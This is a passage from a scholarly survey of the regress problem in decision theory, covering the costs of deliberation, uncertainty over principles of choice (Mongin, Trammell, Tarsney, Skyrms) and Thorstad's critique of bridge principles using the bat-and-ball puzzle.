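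The regress can then stop. The best level-2 rule, b₂, selects "always small" whatever the wage, so it is constant. If all constant level-2 rules cost the same, none is cheaper than b₂ and every varying rule is more expensive, so at level 3 the firm keeps b₂ at both wages. If constant rules also cost the same at each later level, the firm has no reason to change its mind again.

This is a counterexample to Mongin's result as he states it. The rule b₁ is not constant and the costs satisfy his assumption, yet the regress converges at both wages. The gap in the proof is the step from b₁ to the constant rule with the same output. That constant rule is cheaper than b₁, but another constant rule may be cheaper still, by enough to make up for its lower profit. His assumption does not rule this out because it applies only to comparisons between rules with different numbers of decisions.

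The proof works if all constant rules at a given level cost the same, which Mongin seems to take for granted. He introduces the assumption with the words "ceteris paribus", which could mean that only the number of decisions affects a rule's cost. The first step doesn't require exact equality. With these profits, b₂ selects "always large" at the low wage as long as that rule costs less than 4 more than "always small". But the cost differences must also be small enough at every later level.

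If the higher levels don't all endorse the same choice, the output may never settle. At the low wage, the large output is better by 4 before the firm counts any costs, but worse by 1 once the costs of level-1 rules are included. Suppose that at level 2, the constant rule that leads to the small output costs 2 more than the one that leads to the large output. The large output is then better by 1. If the same difference at level 3 favours the small output, the large output is again worse by 1. The differences could keep alternating at every level, and the firm would then switch between the two outputs forever. Mongin's assumption permits such costs, provided that varying rules are always more expensive.

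His assumption therefore allows three kinds of regress at the low wage. The rules may change forever while the output stays the same, both may settle after one change, or both may change forever. To tell which will happen, we need to know the costs of the individual rules, not just how many decisions each rule includes.

### Reflective coherence

Mongin used his result to argue that optimizing is sometimes irrational, not to end the regress. Simon had argued that a rational person need not optimize, but Mongin reads him as accepting that optimizing is one way of being rational. Mongin calls this the conciliatory account. In 1984 he used the regress to support this account, but he later decided that the regress counted against it.

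In *L'optimisation est-elle un critère de rationalité individuelle ?*, Mongin (1992) says only that the regress "may be" vicious and that none of the paper's arguments is decisive. By 2000 he considers the regress the only significant argument against the rationality of optimizing, but adds that it works only if defenders of optimization bear the burden of proof.

Mongin needs a further premise to argue from a diverging regress to irrationality. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* he uses reflective coherence. An agent can apply a principle of choice to her circumstances alone, or to her circumstances together with how she applied the principle to them. An application of the principle is reflectively coherent if both lead to the same conclusions. Mongin derives this requirement from a more general one, that people should check whether their use of a principle is consistent with the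 principle. His example from ethics is someone who tries to bring about a tolerant society by killing the intolerant.

Some defenders of optimization reply that reflective coherence is irrelevant. Mongin agrees that it may be irrelevant to an economist who only wants to predict or describe what people do, and he suggests that Simon never discussed the regress because he was mainly interested in prediction and description. But if we are asking whether optimizing is rational, Mongin thinks that incoherence is a good reason to give up the principle in the cases where it occurs, and that we may reject the resulting choice as inappropriate.

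This is a reasonable requirement, but it is not clear that the firm violates it. When each distinct decision cost 1, the firm's calculations led to the same output at every level. The firm is reflectively coherent if its conclusions are outputs, but not if they include the rules. Even then, the incoherence is a weak reason to call the output inappropriate, since every level leads to the same one. When "always large" cost 6, the firm had to withdraw its original choice at the low wage. But optimization corrected the mistake at the next level, and optimizing at every level above could then confirm that advice.

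To make a stronger case against optimization, Mongin would need a firm whose output never settles, as in the example with alternating costs. His proof does not cover that example because it requires constant rules to have equal costs, and with equal costs the output never changes.

Others reply that every principle of choice is reflectively incoherent, so the fault can't count against optimization in particular. Mongin points out that this reply would hardly defend optimization, since it would leave it no better justified than its rivals. He also thinks the reply's premise is false. A firm could optimize up to some level, and above it always adopt the rule from the level below, whatever the wage. This routine is stationary by design. For example, the firm could find b₁, select b₁ at level 2 without considering the costs, and confirm the selection at every later level.

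Mongin admits that such routines may be grossly inefficient. With the costs in the second table, this routine would leave the firm with 3 at the low wage and a loss of 3 at the high wage, before the cost of any higher-level rules. "Always small" would have left it with 5 and 3. The firm could also use the same method to make any other level-1 rule stationary, including the one that sets the small output at the low wage and the large output at the high wage. With the costs in the first table, a firm that always confirmed this rule would pass Mongin's test and an optimizing firm would fail it, even though the optimizing firm would choose the more profitable output at both wages.

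## Convergence over theories and over time

Mongin's firm always knew that it should maximize profit, and only the costs it counted changed from level to level. But an agent can also be unsure which principle of choice is correct, and this uncertainty produces a regress even if deliberation uses no resources.

Suppose the saver is considering a fund equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to her. Under expected utility theory, the fund is worth 50. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes, which could make the fund worth less. If the saver thinks either view might be right, she seems to need a second-order theory about how to choose when unsure which first-order theory is right. She could follow the theory she finds most probable, or average the values the theories give. If she is also unsure which of these methods is right, she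 needs a third-order theory, and so on.

### Doubt without costs

Tarsney (2019), in a draft of *Metanormative Regress*, distinguishes this regress from the one about whether deliberating is worth the effort. He imagines an unbounded agent, which works out every logical consequence of its beliefs instantly and without effort but has no special insight into which principles of choice are correct. It never has to ask whether a calculation is worth doing, so it does not face the problem that Lipman and Mongin discuss, but it can still doubt expected utility theory. Conversely, someone who is certain of expected utility theory but slow at arithmetic faces only the regress about effort.

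Real people usually face both problems, and solving one does not solve the other. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) points out that even if we knew how an ideal reasoner should act when unsure at every level, we would still have to explain how a finite person could approximate this.

In 2021 the economist Philip Trammell proved that, under certain conditions, the regress of uncertainty converges. His result is about ideal reasoners, and he explicitly sets aside the limits of real ones.

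### Trammell's theorem

Trammell begins with finitely many acts and states, and a number for how good each act is in each state. He wants to derive each act's subjective choiceworthiness, a single number for how good a choice the act is for a particular person given everything she believes. In his example, he has a back injury and doesn't know whether a doctor would cure it, but he is certain that going to the doctor is the better choice.

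He takes subjective choiceworthiness to be cardinal, so the sizes of the differences between options matter as well as their order. Choosing a slightly less competent doctor would be a little worse, and staying at home would be much worse.

A level-1 theory, such as expected utility theory, takes the possible values of each act, with their probabilities, and returns a single value for the act. A level-2 theory does the same with the values that the level-1 theories return, weighted by how probable the agent finds each theory, and so on for higher levels. A theory's value for an act is defined as the subjective choiceworthiness the act would have for someone who knew that the theory was correct and had the same beliefs as the agent about the level below.

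The theorem has five conditions:

- **Finiteness:** the agent gives positive probability to only finitely many theories.
- **Completeness:** each theory returns a value for every act, whatever the probabilities.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the values at one level produce only small changes in the values that a theory returns at the next.
- **The Dominance Principle:** if the theories at some level return different values for an act, its subjective choiceworthiness lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.
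- **The Analog Principle:** the same theory is correct at every level, so the agent's probabilities for the theories are also the same at every level.

**Trammell's first theorem.** If these conditions hold, every act in any finite set has exactly one subjective choiceworthiness.

Trammell illustrates the theorem with two theories that the agent finds equally probable at every level. One returns an act's expected value. The other is more cautious and returns the average of the expected value and the lowest possible value. Applied to the saver's fund, his example gives these values:

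| Level | Expected value | Cautious theory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 31.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 34.38 | 32.81 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 33.59 | 33.20 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 33.40 | 33.30 | 0.10 |

At level 2, the saver is unsure whether the fund is worth 50 or 25. The expected value is 37.5, and the cautious theory gives 31.25, halfway between 37.5 and 25. The difference between the two theories' values shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, so both values approach the same number. The expected value plus twice the cautious value is always 100, so three times that number is 100. The fund is therefore worth 33⅓ to her, although she is not certain of either theory at any level.

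The level at which the theories start to agree depends on the alternative to the fund. If she could have 30 for certain instead, both theories rank the fund higher from level 2 onwards. If she could have 33, they agree from level 4. If she could have exactly 33⅓, the two options are equal in value in the limit, but the theories disagree at every finite level because the first column stays above 33⅓ and the second stays below it. In general, the theories all rank two acts the same way from some finite level on, unless the acts have equal value in the limit.

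### Why the range closes

The proof tracks the lowest and highest values that the theories assign to an act. By the Dominance Principle, all the values at the next level lie strictly between them, so the lowest value keeps rising and the highest keeps falling, and each must approach a limit.

If the lowest and highest values approached different limits, say 30 and 40, the lists of values at successive levels would come as close as we like to some list whose lowest value is 30 and whose highest is 40. By the Dominance Principle, applying the theories to that list would give only values above 30. By continuity, the same would be true of any sufficiently similar list. But the hierarchy contains such lists, and its lowest value never rises above 30. This is a contradiction, so the two limits are the same.

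The argument applies the same theories at every level, so it needs the Analog Principle. If the theories change from level to level, the range of values may not shrink to a single point. Suppose that at each level one theory puts the fund's value near the top of the previous range and another puts it near the bottom, so that the range loses a quarter of its length at level 1, a ninth at level 2, a sixteenth at level 3, and so on. The range runs from 12.5 to 87.5 at level 1 and from 20 to 80 at level 4. It keeps shrinking, but only towards the range from 25 to 75.

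Trammell responds by continuing to level ω, where theories take account of the values at all the finite levels. One theory might return the midpoint, 50, and another a more cautious 40. The saver may also be unsure which of these theories is right, so there is a level ω + 1, and so on.

Trammell's second theorem applies to agents who accept the Dominance Principle and, at every ordinal level, give positive probability to only finitely many theories, all of them complete. For these agents, every act in any finite set has exactly one subjective choiceworthiness.

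This version needs neither continuity nor the Analog Principle. Whenever the theories at one level assign different values to an act, the lowest value at the next level is strictly higher. Each such increase passes a rational number that no other increase passes. Since there are only countably many rational numbers, the increases must stop at some level before ω₁, where all the theories assign the act the same value.

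In 2017, Tarsney objected to an earlier suggestion that a simple rule at level ω could settle whatever the finite levels left open, because a person can be unsure about rules at level ω too. The second theorem meets this objection by allowing doubt at ω and at every level above it. But it requires the agent to be certain of the Dominance Principle throughout, and Trammell concedes that people may rarely or never have such certainty.

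### When an extreme theory persists

Some theories violate the Dominance Principle. Minimax, for example, values each act at its lowest possible value. Trammell calls such theories stubborn and shows that assigning even a small probability to one of them can determine the result.

With his numbers converted to dollars, one option pays $10,000 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays $1 for certain. The agent gives expected value a probability of 0.99 and minimax 0.01 at every level. Under minimax, the first option is always worth nothing. Under expected value, it is worth $9,900 at level 1, but at level 2 that figure has only a 99% chance of being right, so the value falls to $9,801. The value falls by another 1% at each level, and from level 917 on it is below $1, so the certain dollar ranks higher under both theories.

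The values converge in this case because the highest keeps falling towards the lowest, but Trammell himself finds the resulting conclusion deeply counterintuitive. If the agent also gives some probability to maximax, which values each act at its highest possible value, the values don't converge, because at every level the first option is worth nothing under one theory and $10,000 under the other.

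Trammell points out that the range will still close if levels without any stubborn theories keep occurring, however rarely, but it is hard to see why they would. Someone who thinks minimax might be correct at levels 11 and 13 has no obvious reason to exclude it at level 12, and doing so would violate the Analog Principle.

In *Metanormative Regress*, the published version of the 2019 draft, Tarsney replies that many widely discussed theories fail Trammell's conditions. One is My Favourite Theory, on which an agent follows the theory she finds most probable. If that theory also gives the highest value, My Favourite Theory returns that same value, not one strictly between the highest and the lowest. Tarsney also thinks that an unbounded agent should probably give some probability to infinitely many theories, whose values may have no upper or lower bound.

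Convergence can fail when there are infinitely many theories, even if the values are bounded. Suppose that for every whole number *n* above 1, one theory gives weight 1/*n* to the expected value and the rest to the lowest possible value, and another gives the rest to the highest. Each result is strictly between these extremes, but some results come as close to each extreme as we like, so the range never shrinks.

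### Comparing values across theories

The table for the fund puts a value of 50 under one theory and a value of 25 under another on a single scale. A theory that only ranks the acts provides no such values, so the theorems do not cover it. Tarsney mentions My Favourite Option, under which an agent should choose the act most likely to be permissible. It provides no obvious measure of how much better one act is than another.

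Even theories that return numbers may not share a scale. The philosopher William MacAskill constructed an example in which this prevents convergence. Act 2 is better than act 1 by 1 in a state with probability 18/23, and act 1 is better by 4 in the only other state. The agent gives probability 18/23 to expected value, and 5/23 to a theory that takes the square root of each act's advantage over the worse act before averaging. Expected value favours act 1 by 2/23, while the square-root theory favours act 2 by 8/23. The less probable theory therefore favours its act by four times as much as the more probable theory does, which recreates the original problem with the acts exchanged. If the agent may rescale the values before each new level, the two problems alternate forever.

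Trammell does not allow the rescaling. Every value in his hierarchy is the subjective choiceworthiness an act would have under some supposition, so all the values are on one scale by definition. He also rejects the square-root theory, because its comparisons with expected value depend on the unit. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies an advantage by 100 but its square root by 10.

This answers MacAskill's example, but it assumes a common scale instead of finding one. The assumption seems reasonable for the saver, since both of her theories concern the same fund and she can express their results as sums she would accept for certain. It is much harder to say how many units of a utilitarian's total welfare are as important as a Kantian's duty not to lie. Tarsney's 2017 work reviews several methods for comparing moral theories. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the difference between the best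 and worst available acts as equally large under every theory. Andrew Sepielli objected that the scales then change from one choice to the next, so an agent might have to follow a course of action she knows is worse under every theory she takes seriously. Other methods equalize the variance or another measure of spread, and Tarsney finds none obviously preferable to the rest.

Trammell's results also apply to moral theories that share a cardinal scale. But if a person is also unsure about the facts, the way she combines the two kinds of uncertainty can change which act she should choose. Suppose there are three moral theories and three states, and she is certain that an act's value is its second-lowest possible value. Act B is worth 3 in all nine cases. Under the first moral theory, act A is worth 1 in one state, 2 in another and 4 in the third. Under the other two theories, it is worth 4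 in every state. If she considers all nine cases together, act A is worth 2, so she should choose B. If she first applies the rule within each moral theory, she gets 2, 4 and 4 for act A. Applying the rule again to those three values gives 4, so she should choose A. The convergence theorems do not determine which method is right.

### Stopping at the second level

Tarsney would end the regress without convergence. He argues that if principles applied only to agents who accept them, an agent unsure between conflicting principles could act rationally only by using a higher-level principle. A reasonable agent will have doubts at every level, so it could never act rationally. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that at least one principle applies to agents whatever they believe about it.

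He also has an argument that does not depend on the regress. People can be wrong about what is rational, and when they are, they must be violating some standard they do not accept.

Brian Weatherson draws the stronger conclusion that the correct first-order principles apply to everyone, so doubts about them are irrelevant to what a person should do. Tarsney's main objection is a case from Abelard Podgorski. An agent gives equal probability to two moral theories and can choose between a safe act worth 0 and a risky act with two equally likely outcomes. The first theory values these outcomes at 1 and −2, and the second at −2 and 1. The risky act has an expected value of −0.5 under either theory, so Weatherson's view requires the safe act. But the agent also knows that the first outcome will occur only if the first theory is true, and the second outcome only if the second theory is true, so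 she can be certain that the risky act is worth 1.

Tarsney instead exempts a single second-order principle from doubt, namely that an agent should maximize expected choiceworthiness. The agent does this by averaging over her beliefs about how much reason there is to do each act, without taking into account her beliefs about what rationality requires. Tarsney offers this as an illustration and says that a principle allowing other attitudes to risk would work as well.

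His answer and Trammell's can recommend different acts. If the saver maximizes expected choiceworthiness, the fund is worth 50 to her no matter how likely she thinks the cautious theory is to be correct, so she would prefer it to a guaranteed 40. In Trammell's hierarchy, the fund is worth 33⅓ and she would take the 40.

In the 2019 draft, Tarsney identified two ways in which the regress could return. First, if the principle only prohibited inferior acts, it would leave open what to do when several acts were tied for best, so he revised it to permit any of them. Second, the agent might be unsure how to compare values across theories. The published paper treats this as uncertainty about where each theory's values lie on one universal scale, so that the agent can average over it like any other uncertainty about value. Trammell makes a similar assumption. Tarsney also admits in the draft that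 the principle cannot guide a person through her doubts about rationality itself.

Sepielli suggests that a person may act on a principle as long as she does not consciously feel unsure about it, just as a practised guitarist plays a chord without wondering which strings are which. But he accepts that this explains only how people manage to act, and that not feeling doubt does not make an act any less reckless. Robinson (2025) discusses a similar regress for designers of AI systems in *The AI-design regress*, and argues that existing strategies stop at points that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

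### Deliberation that settles over time

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms studies convergence over time within a single decision problem. The agent assigns each of her acts a probability that she will choose it. These probabilities can affect how good the acts look, so she recalculates their expected utilities, raises the probabilities of the better ones, and repeats. If the probabilities stop changing, she has reached a deliberational equilibrium, which is a fixed point of her probabilities, not of her set of options.

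The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* uses one of Skyrms's rules for revising the probabilities. It first averages the expected utilities of the acts, using their current probabilities as weights. The excess of an act is the amount by which its expected utility exceeds this average, or zero if it does not. The rule is

new probability of an act = (*k* × old probability + excess of the act) ÷ (*k* + sum of all the excesses),

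where *k* is a positive number. The larger it is, the smaller the agent's steps.

Suppose Ann is hiding from Bob in either the attic or the cellar. Escaping him is worth 10 to her, and the attic's greater comfort is worth another 2. Bob knows her so well that if she gives the attic probability *p*, he will look there with probability *p*. The attic therefore has an expected utility of 12 − 10*p*, and the cellar has 10*p*. If *p* is 0.5, the attic looks better, by 7 to 5. With *k* = 10, she raises *p* to about 0.55, then 0.57, then 0.58, and *p* approaches 0.6, where both places have an expected utility of 6.

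Ann must choose a value for *k* before she can use this procedure. If she chooses 1, she goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.23, 0.88 and 0.15, and keeps swinging between the two hiding places. The equilibrium at 0.6 still exists, but she does not reach it.

The choice of rule can also matter. *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* examines groups in which agents may interact only with their neighbours. In such groups, rules that lead to the same outcome in Skyrms's book can lead to different outcomes, and these need not be Nash equilibria.

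The equilibrium also doesn't determine how long Ann should deliberate. If she had to hide immediately, using her current probabilities, her expected payoff would be 22*p* − 20*p*². This is 6 at the start, when *p* is 0.5, and 6 again at the equilibrium. If deliberating itself reduces her payoff, continuing to equilibrium leaves her worse off than not deliberating. With *k* = 10, a single round would raise her expected payoff to 6.05, and every later round would lower it. So if each round takes 0.02 off her payoff, she should stop after one. To find this out, she would have to compare different amounts of deliberation, which are not among the acts whose probabilities she is revising. She could add them and apply the same method to the larger problem, but then she would have to decide how many rounds to spend on that.

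## Whether an act inherits the rationality of the procedure behind it

Limit models and convergence theorems both identify a rational option in a high-level decision problem. That option is usually a way of deliberating, whereas the saver wants to know whether it is rational to put away $6,000. Suppose her best option in the limit problem is to work through the spreadsheet and save whatever sum it gives, and that sum turns out to be $6,000. The model ranks this option above the others, but it does not separately rank the act of saving $6,000 once the spreadsheet is done. "Save $6,000 now" is also in the limit problem, but it is a lower-ranked option in which she never opens the spreadsheet.

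A theorist needs a bridge principle to infer the rationality of an act from the rationality of the procedure behind it. Thorstad calls this approach the way of indirection because it assesses acts through the deliberation that produced them.

### Two bridge principles

Thorstad formulates one principle for each family of results.

The **bridge for limit models** is the principle that an act or way of deliberating at a lower level is rational if and only if the best option in the limit problem, o*, entails it.

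**Bridge for convergence theorems.** An act o is rational if there is some level α such that the rational option at every level above α eventually leads the agent to do o.

An option entails an act here if carrying it out includes or results in the act. If o* is to use the spreadsheet, then working on the spreadsheet is rational, and so is saving the resulting $6,000. Asking a colleague whether to use it is irrational, because o* does not include that step. The bridge for convergence theorems is weaker, because it applies only to the final act and does not apply at all if the levels never agree, as with the firm whose output kept alternating.

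Neither theorem includes its bridge principle as a premise. Lipman's conclusion, for example, is only about what an agent will do. Even for agents whose perceptions are reasonable, a defender of the bridge principle would need an argument that rationality passes from procedures to acts.

### Simon's case and the hotel booker

The usual argument comes from Herbert Simon, who distinguished two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals and circumstances, however she arrived at it. Simon calls behaviour procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation" in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976). A saver who picks the ideal amount to save by throwing dice is substantively but not procedurally rational. Barros argues in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality* (2010) that procedural rationality describes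 Simon's view of rational behaviour better than his more famous phrase, "bounded rationality", which served mainly to criticise other theories.

Thorstad describes indirection as the orthodox view among theorists of bounded rationality. It appeals to them because most of the effort of thinking goes into procedures. Once the saver has a figure, transferring that sum takes no more thought than transferring another. A theory that judged only the transfer would ignore most of what makes her a bounded agent.

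A defender can add that advice about procedures and advice about acts should fit together. Suppose it is rational for the saver to use the spreadsheet but irrational to save the sum it gives. She could follow both pieces of advice only by finding out which other sum is better, and that would take the extra thought that was not worth the effort.

Thorstad's main example is someone booking a hotel room for a conference by satisficing, Simon's method of taking the first option that is good enough. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and comes with a continental breakfast. She goes through the rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four aspirations.

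This method has predictable limitations. It treats rooms at $149, $100 and $1 alike, and it ignores anything outside the four aspirations, such as a rewards programme. It also doesn't allow a strength to make up for a weakness, so she will reject a room without breakfast even if the saving would buy the best breakfast in town. She may therefore pass up an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away, and then book a barely satisfactory one for nearly $150.

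The method can still be the best one available. Suppose that checking a room against the aspirations takes $1 worth of her time, that weighing up all its features takes $5 worth, and that she looks at ten rooms either way. Satisficing gets her a room worth, on average, $60 more to her than its price, which leaves $50 after the cost of the search. Weighing everything up would get her $85 on average, which leaves $35. She therefore does better on average by satisficing, even though this time she books a room worth only $20 more than its price after rejecting one worth $90 more than its price. Thorstad also supports such shortcuts on the grounds that people are often unable to carry out the more complex method, and that in some settings simple rules reliably give better results even before anyone counts the effort.

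It matters that she saw the better room, because if she had never reached it on the list, booking the satisfactory room could have been the best act given what she knew, and no bridge principle would be needed to call it rational. In Thorstad's case she had the facts, and would probably reverse her choice if someone drew her attention to them. The bridge principle still makes her booking rational, because satisficing was a rational way to choose.

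In 1921 the economist Frank Knight took a different view of such cases. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Knight wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation costs more than it is worth. Applied to the hotel, his remark brings out a tension between three claims:

- It was rational to satisfice.
- It was irrational to book the room that satisficing picked.
- It is never rational to act irrationally.

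If rationality passes from procedures to acts, these claims cannot all be true. Knight rejects the claim that it is never rational to act irrationally, which most philosophers would be reluctant to do. Defenders of indirection deny that the booking was irrational. Thorstad keeps all three claims and denies that rationality passes from procedures to acts, a view he calls level separation.

Denying that the act was irrational is harder when more is at stake. Thorstad describes a mother so occupied with paying for food and electricity that she gives little thought to long-term debt. This may be a rational use of limited attention, but she takes out a loan that she can't repay, and her family is evicted. Thorstad thinks that her family can blame her for the loan, and infers that taking it was irrational. The inference assumes that only irrational acts are blameworthy, but a well-planned and profitable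 theft seems blameworthy without being irrational, unless "irrational" just means "wrong".

Thorstad also observes that people who learn that they borrowed too much or booked the wrong room usually want to change their choice rather than defend it as the result of a good procedure. But indirection can explain this. Once someone points out the better room, the hotel booker no longer needs to do the extra thinking to find it, so a rational procedure would now lead her to switch.

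### The argument from the bat and the ball

Thorstad's main objection is that indirection erases distinctions by requiring the same verdict on an act, the deliberation that led to it, and the metacognition that allowed that deliberation. The example comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

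Many people answer 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. On the usual explanation, people replace "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00" and solve the easier puzzle that results, a mistake that psychologists call attribute substitution. To include an act as well as a belief, Thorstad imagines that the person makes a small bet on her answer. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

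1. Her belief that the ball costs 10 cents is irrational, and so is her bet.
2. Her deliberation, which relied on attribute substitution, was irrational.
3. Her metacognition, which let this deliberation go ahead, was rational.
4. If the bridge principle is true, whatever results from rational metacognition is rational.
5. "Rational" has the same sense throughout, so nothing is both rational and irrational.
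6. Therefore, the bridge principle is false.

Thorstad assumes for simplicity that nobody deliberates above D2, the level of metacognition. The bridge for limit models conflicts with premises 1 and 2, since it covers deliberation as well as acts. The bridge for convergence theorems conflicts only with premise 1.

Thorstad concentrates on premise 3. Metacognition monitors a line of thought for signs of error and controls whether it continues. Good control has to balance the risk of trusting a bad shortcut against the risk of interrupting a good one. The only way never to trust a bad shortcut is to interrupt them all, which would waste a great deal of effort. So a person with a rational policy will sometimes trust a bad shortcut.

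An invented example shows how premises 2 and 3 could both be true. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $1, that careful calculation costs 6 cents' worth of effort and always succeeds, and that breaking off a quick line of thought costs another 3 cents. The person should interrupt herself only if

probability of error × $1 > 9 cents.

If she has a slight doubt, and quick answers that feel like this are wrong 8% of the time, she should carry on with the quick method. But if we ignore the cost of switching, calculation was the better method, because it costs 6 cents and the quick method loses 8 cents on average. So she was right not to interrupt her deliberation, even though she was using the worse method.

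### Evidence that people notice the risk

Psychologists first thought that people who answer "10 cents" fail to monitor their reasoning and never suspect a mistake. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) tested this in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* with a control puzzle that has no trap. A magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, and the magazine costs $2, so subtraction gives the right price for the banana.

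Each of the 248 students solved a standard puzzle and a control, half of them starting with the control, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. On the standard puzzle 21% were right, compared with 98% on the control, and nearly all the wrong answers were the tempting one. Students who gave the tempting answer were significantly less confident in it than in their answer to the control. De Neys and colleagues concluded that these students sensed something questionable about it.

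Machalani, Gallant and colleagues, in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem* (2020), repeated the experiment with 264 students at McGill University. Half solved the standard puzzle, perhaps because some had seen it before, but the 44% who gave the intuitive wrong answer were again less confident in it than in their answer to the control. *Biased but in Doubt* (2011) reports a similar effect for puzzles in which an intuitive belief conflicts with statistics about how common something is. Confidence was about 10% lower on these than on puzzles in which the two agreed.

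A person can be less sure of one answer than of another and still be very sure of both, so Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, compared the test with general-knowledge questions. In two studies, with 59 and 90 students, people were as confident in their wrong answers to the test as in their right answers to the general-knowledge questions. In the larger study, they thought they had solved an average of 2.34 of the test's three puzzles but had solved 1.69, while they underestimated their general-knowledge scores.

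Mata's two later studies used control puzzles closer to those of De Neys and colleagues, and found the same drop in confidence. But confidence in the wrong answers remained high, averaging 6.27 on a scale from 1 to 9 in one study. Mata argues that people can notice something different about a puzzle without realising that their answer is wrong, and that they may sometimes be reacting to superficial features of the wording. *Metareasoning* (2025), an overview of the field, likewise concludes that people who get these puzzles wrong generally do not realise that another answer is available.

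*Intuitive Logic Revisited* (2014) objects to the larger theory behind such experiments, that people intuitively grasp logic and probability even when they answer wrongly. It calls for unusually strong evidence that rules out other explanations.

The disagreement weakens Thorstad's support for premise 3 but does not refute the premise. He claims only that there is no evidence yet of irrational monitoring in this case, and high confidence in wrong answers is some evidence of it. But psychologists chose these puzzles because they mislead people, so someone whose confidence is a good guide in daily life may still be overconfident about them.

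The evidence about control is weaker. Thorstad cites Frederick's observation that people tend not to make the substitution when the numbers are different, which suggests that they usually interrupt bad shortcuts. But this must depend on the numbers chosen. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) told 4,407 people that a drill and a hammer cost $330 together and that the drill costs $300 more than the hammer, then asked for the hammer's price. The correct answer is $15, but 67% answered $30.

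### Which premise to reject

A defender who thinks the mistake lies in metacognition after all would naturally dispute premise 3. Adding $1.10 and 10 cents takes a few seconds and reveals the error. In the invented example, if a wrong answer cost $100 instead of $1, the person should interrupt herself whenever the chance of error was above about one in 1,100. If she didn't, her metacognition would be irrational, and the bridge would no longer imply that her bet was rational.

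Thorstad's evidence about control is compatible with this reply. In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics*, Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016) gave 250 students reasoning tests and measured how sure each had to be before acting. In one task, the students diagnosed imaginary patients and chose whether to treat them or order a blood test. Once the analysis accounted for reasoning ability, students who were less confident, or who demanded more certainty before acting, did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

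Thorstad points out that we would expect these factors to matter if control is rational. But a defender of the bridge could say that the students who did badly had set their standard of certainty too low. The study shows that the standard affects people's answers, but not which standard is rational. The effect was also weak, since the correlation was not significant before the adjustment.

Meyer and colleagues also told people which of their answers were wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, so people corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes. Where they succeeded, they could have found the right answer the first time but hadn't, which may point to a failure of control. But being told of a mistake is new information, and it may have been reasonable not to look for one beforehand.

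Even if this reply is right about the people in the experiments, it does not successfully defend the bridge principle. A principle about rationality should hold in possible cases as well as actual ones, and the invented example stipulates that the person's metacognition is rational. The defender then has to deny that the person's deliberation and bet were irrational, and so reject premises 1 and 2.

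There is a good case for rejecting premise 2. Her deliberation looked worse than calculation only because the comparison left out the 3 cents that switching to calculation would have cost. With those 3 cents included, calculation costs 9 cents and the quick method costs 8. Theorists first added levels to the hierarchy because a real cost of thinking had been left out in the same way. It is also unclear that any better way of deliberating was available to the many people who could not find the right answer even on a second attempt.

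Some people may not have considered the right question. Mata and Ferreira (2018), in *Response*, discuss eye-tracking research in which people who answered such puzzles correctly were more likely to have looked at the crucial premises. Someone who misreads "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "costs $1.00" does the sum correctly for the puzzle she has in mind. Mata and Ferreira add that they did not set out to refute the claim that people detect conflict without being aware of it.

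As for premise 1, the defender can say that her belief is false but not irrational, like the belief of someone who reads the time from a normally reliable clock that has stopped. Thorstad could answer that the person reading the clock lacked a fact, while the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. But arithmetic also contains everything needed to find the trillionth digit of π, and being unsure of that digit is not irrational. The difference seems to be that checking the price of a ball takes seconds. If so, whether the belief is irrational depends partly on how much effort checking takes, and the defender can say that this effort belongs in the assessment of the procedure.

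The remaining reply rejects premise 5, that "rational" has a single sense. The bet is substantively irrational because another bet would have served her better, but procedurally rational because it resulted from appropriate deliberation and control. Simon's definition fits this reply, since he defined procedurally rational behaviour without saying that it is rational in every sense. Knight's remark also stops being paradoxical if he meant that it can be procedurally rational to do something substantively irrational.

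This reply protects the bridge principles by making them much less informative. If "rational" in their conclusions means "procedurally rational", the principles come close to being true by definition. A limit model or convergence theorem could then show that the saver's $6,000 is the outcome of appropriate deliberation, but not that saving $6,000 is better than saving $7,000, which was the question in D0.

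## Whether a bounded agent faces the limit problem

A limit model can show that the saver's $6,000 results from appropriate deliberation only if she faces the limit problem. There are two reasons to doubt that she does. She could not solve a problem with infinitely many levels, or even hold one in mind. And, as Thorstad observes, each extra level is harder to think about and soon brings less benefit, so the upper levels seem to be problems for an agent with far more time than she has.

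### What the theorist does and what the agent does

Lipman replies to the doubt about representation by saying that only the theorist works through the hierarchy, while the agent takes the option that looks best to it. Lipman adds that using infinite ordinals to prove that the model at the top exists does not make that model harder to analyse.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what makes a decision problem the saver's own. A person faces a problem if its options are available to her. She represents it if she has those options in mind and can compare them. It correctly describes her if she does what its solution predicts.

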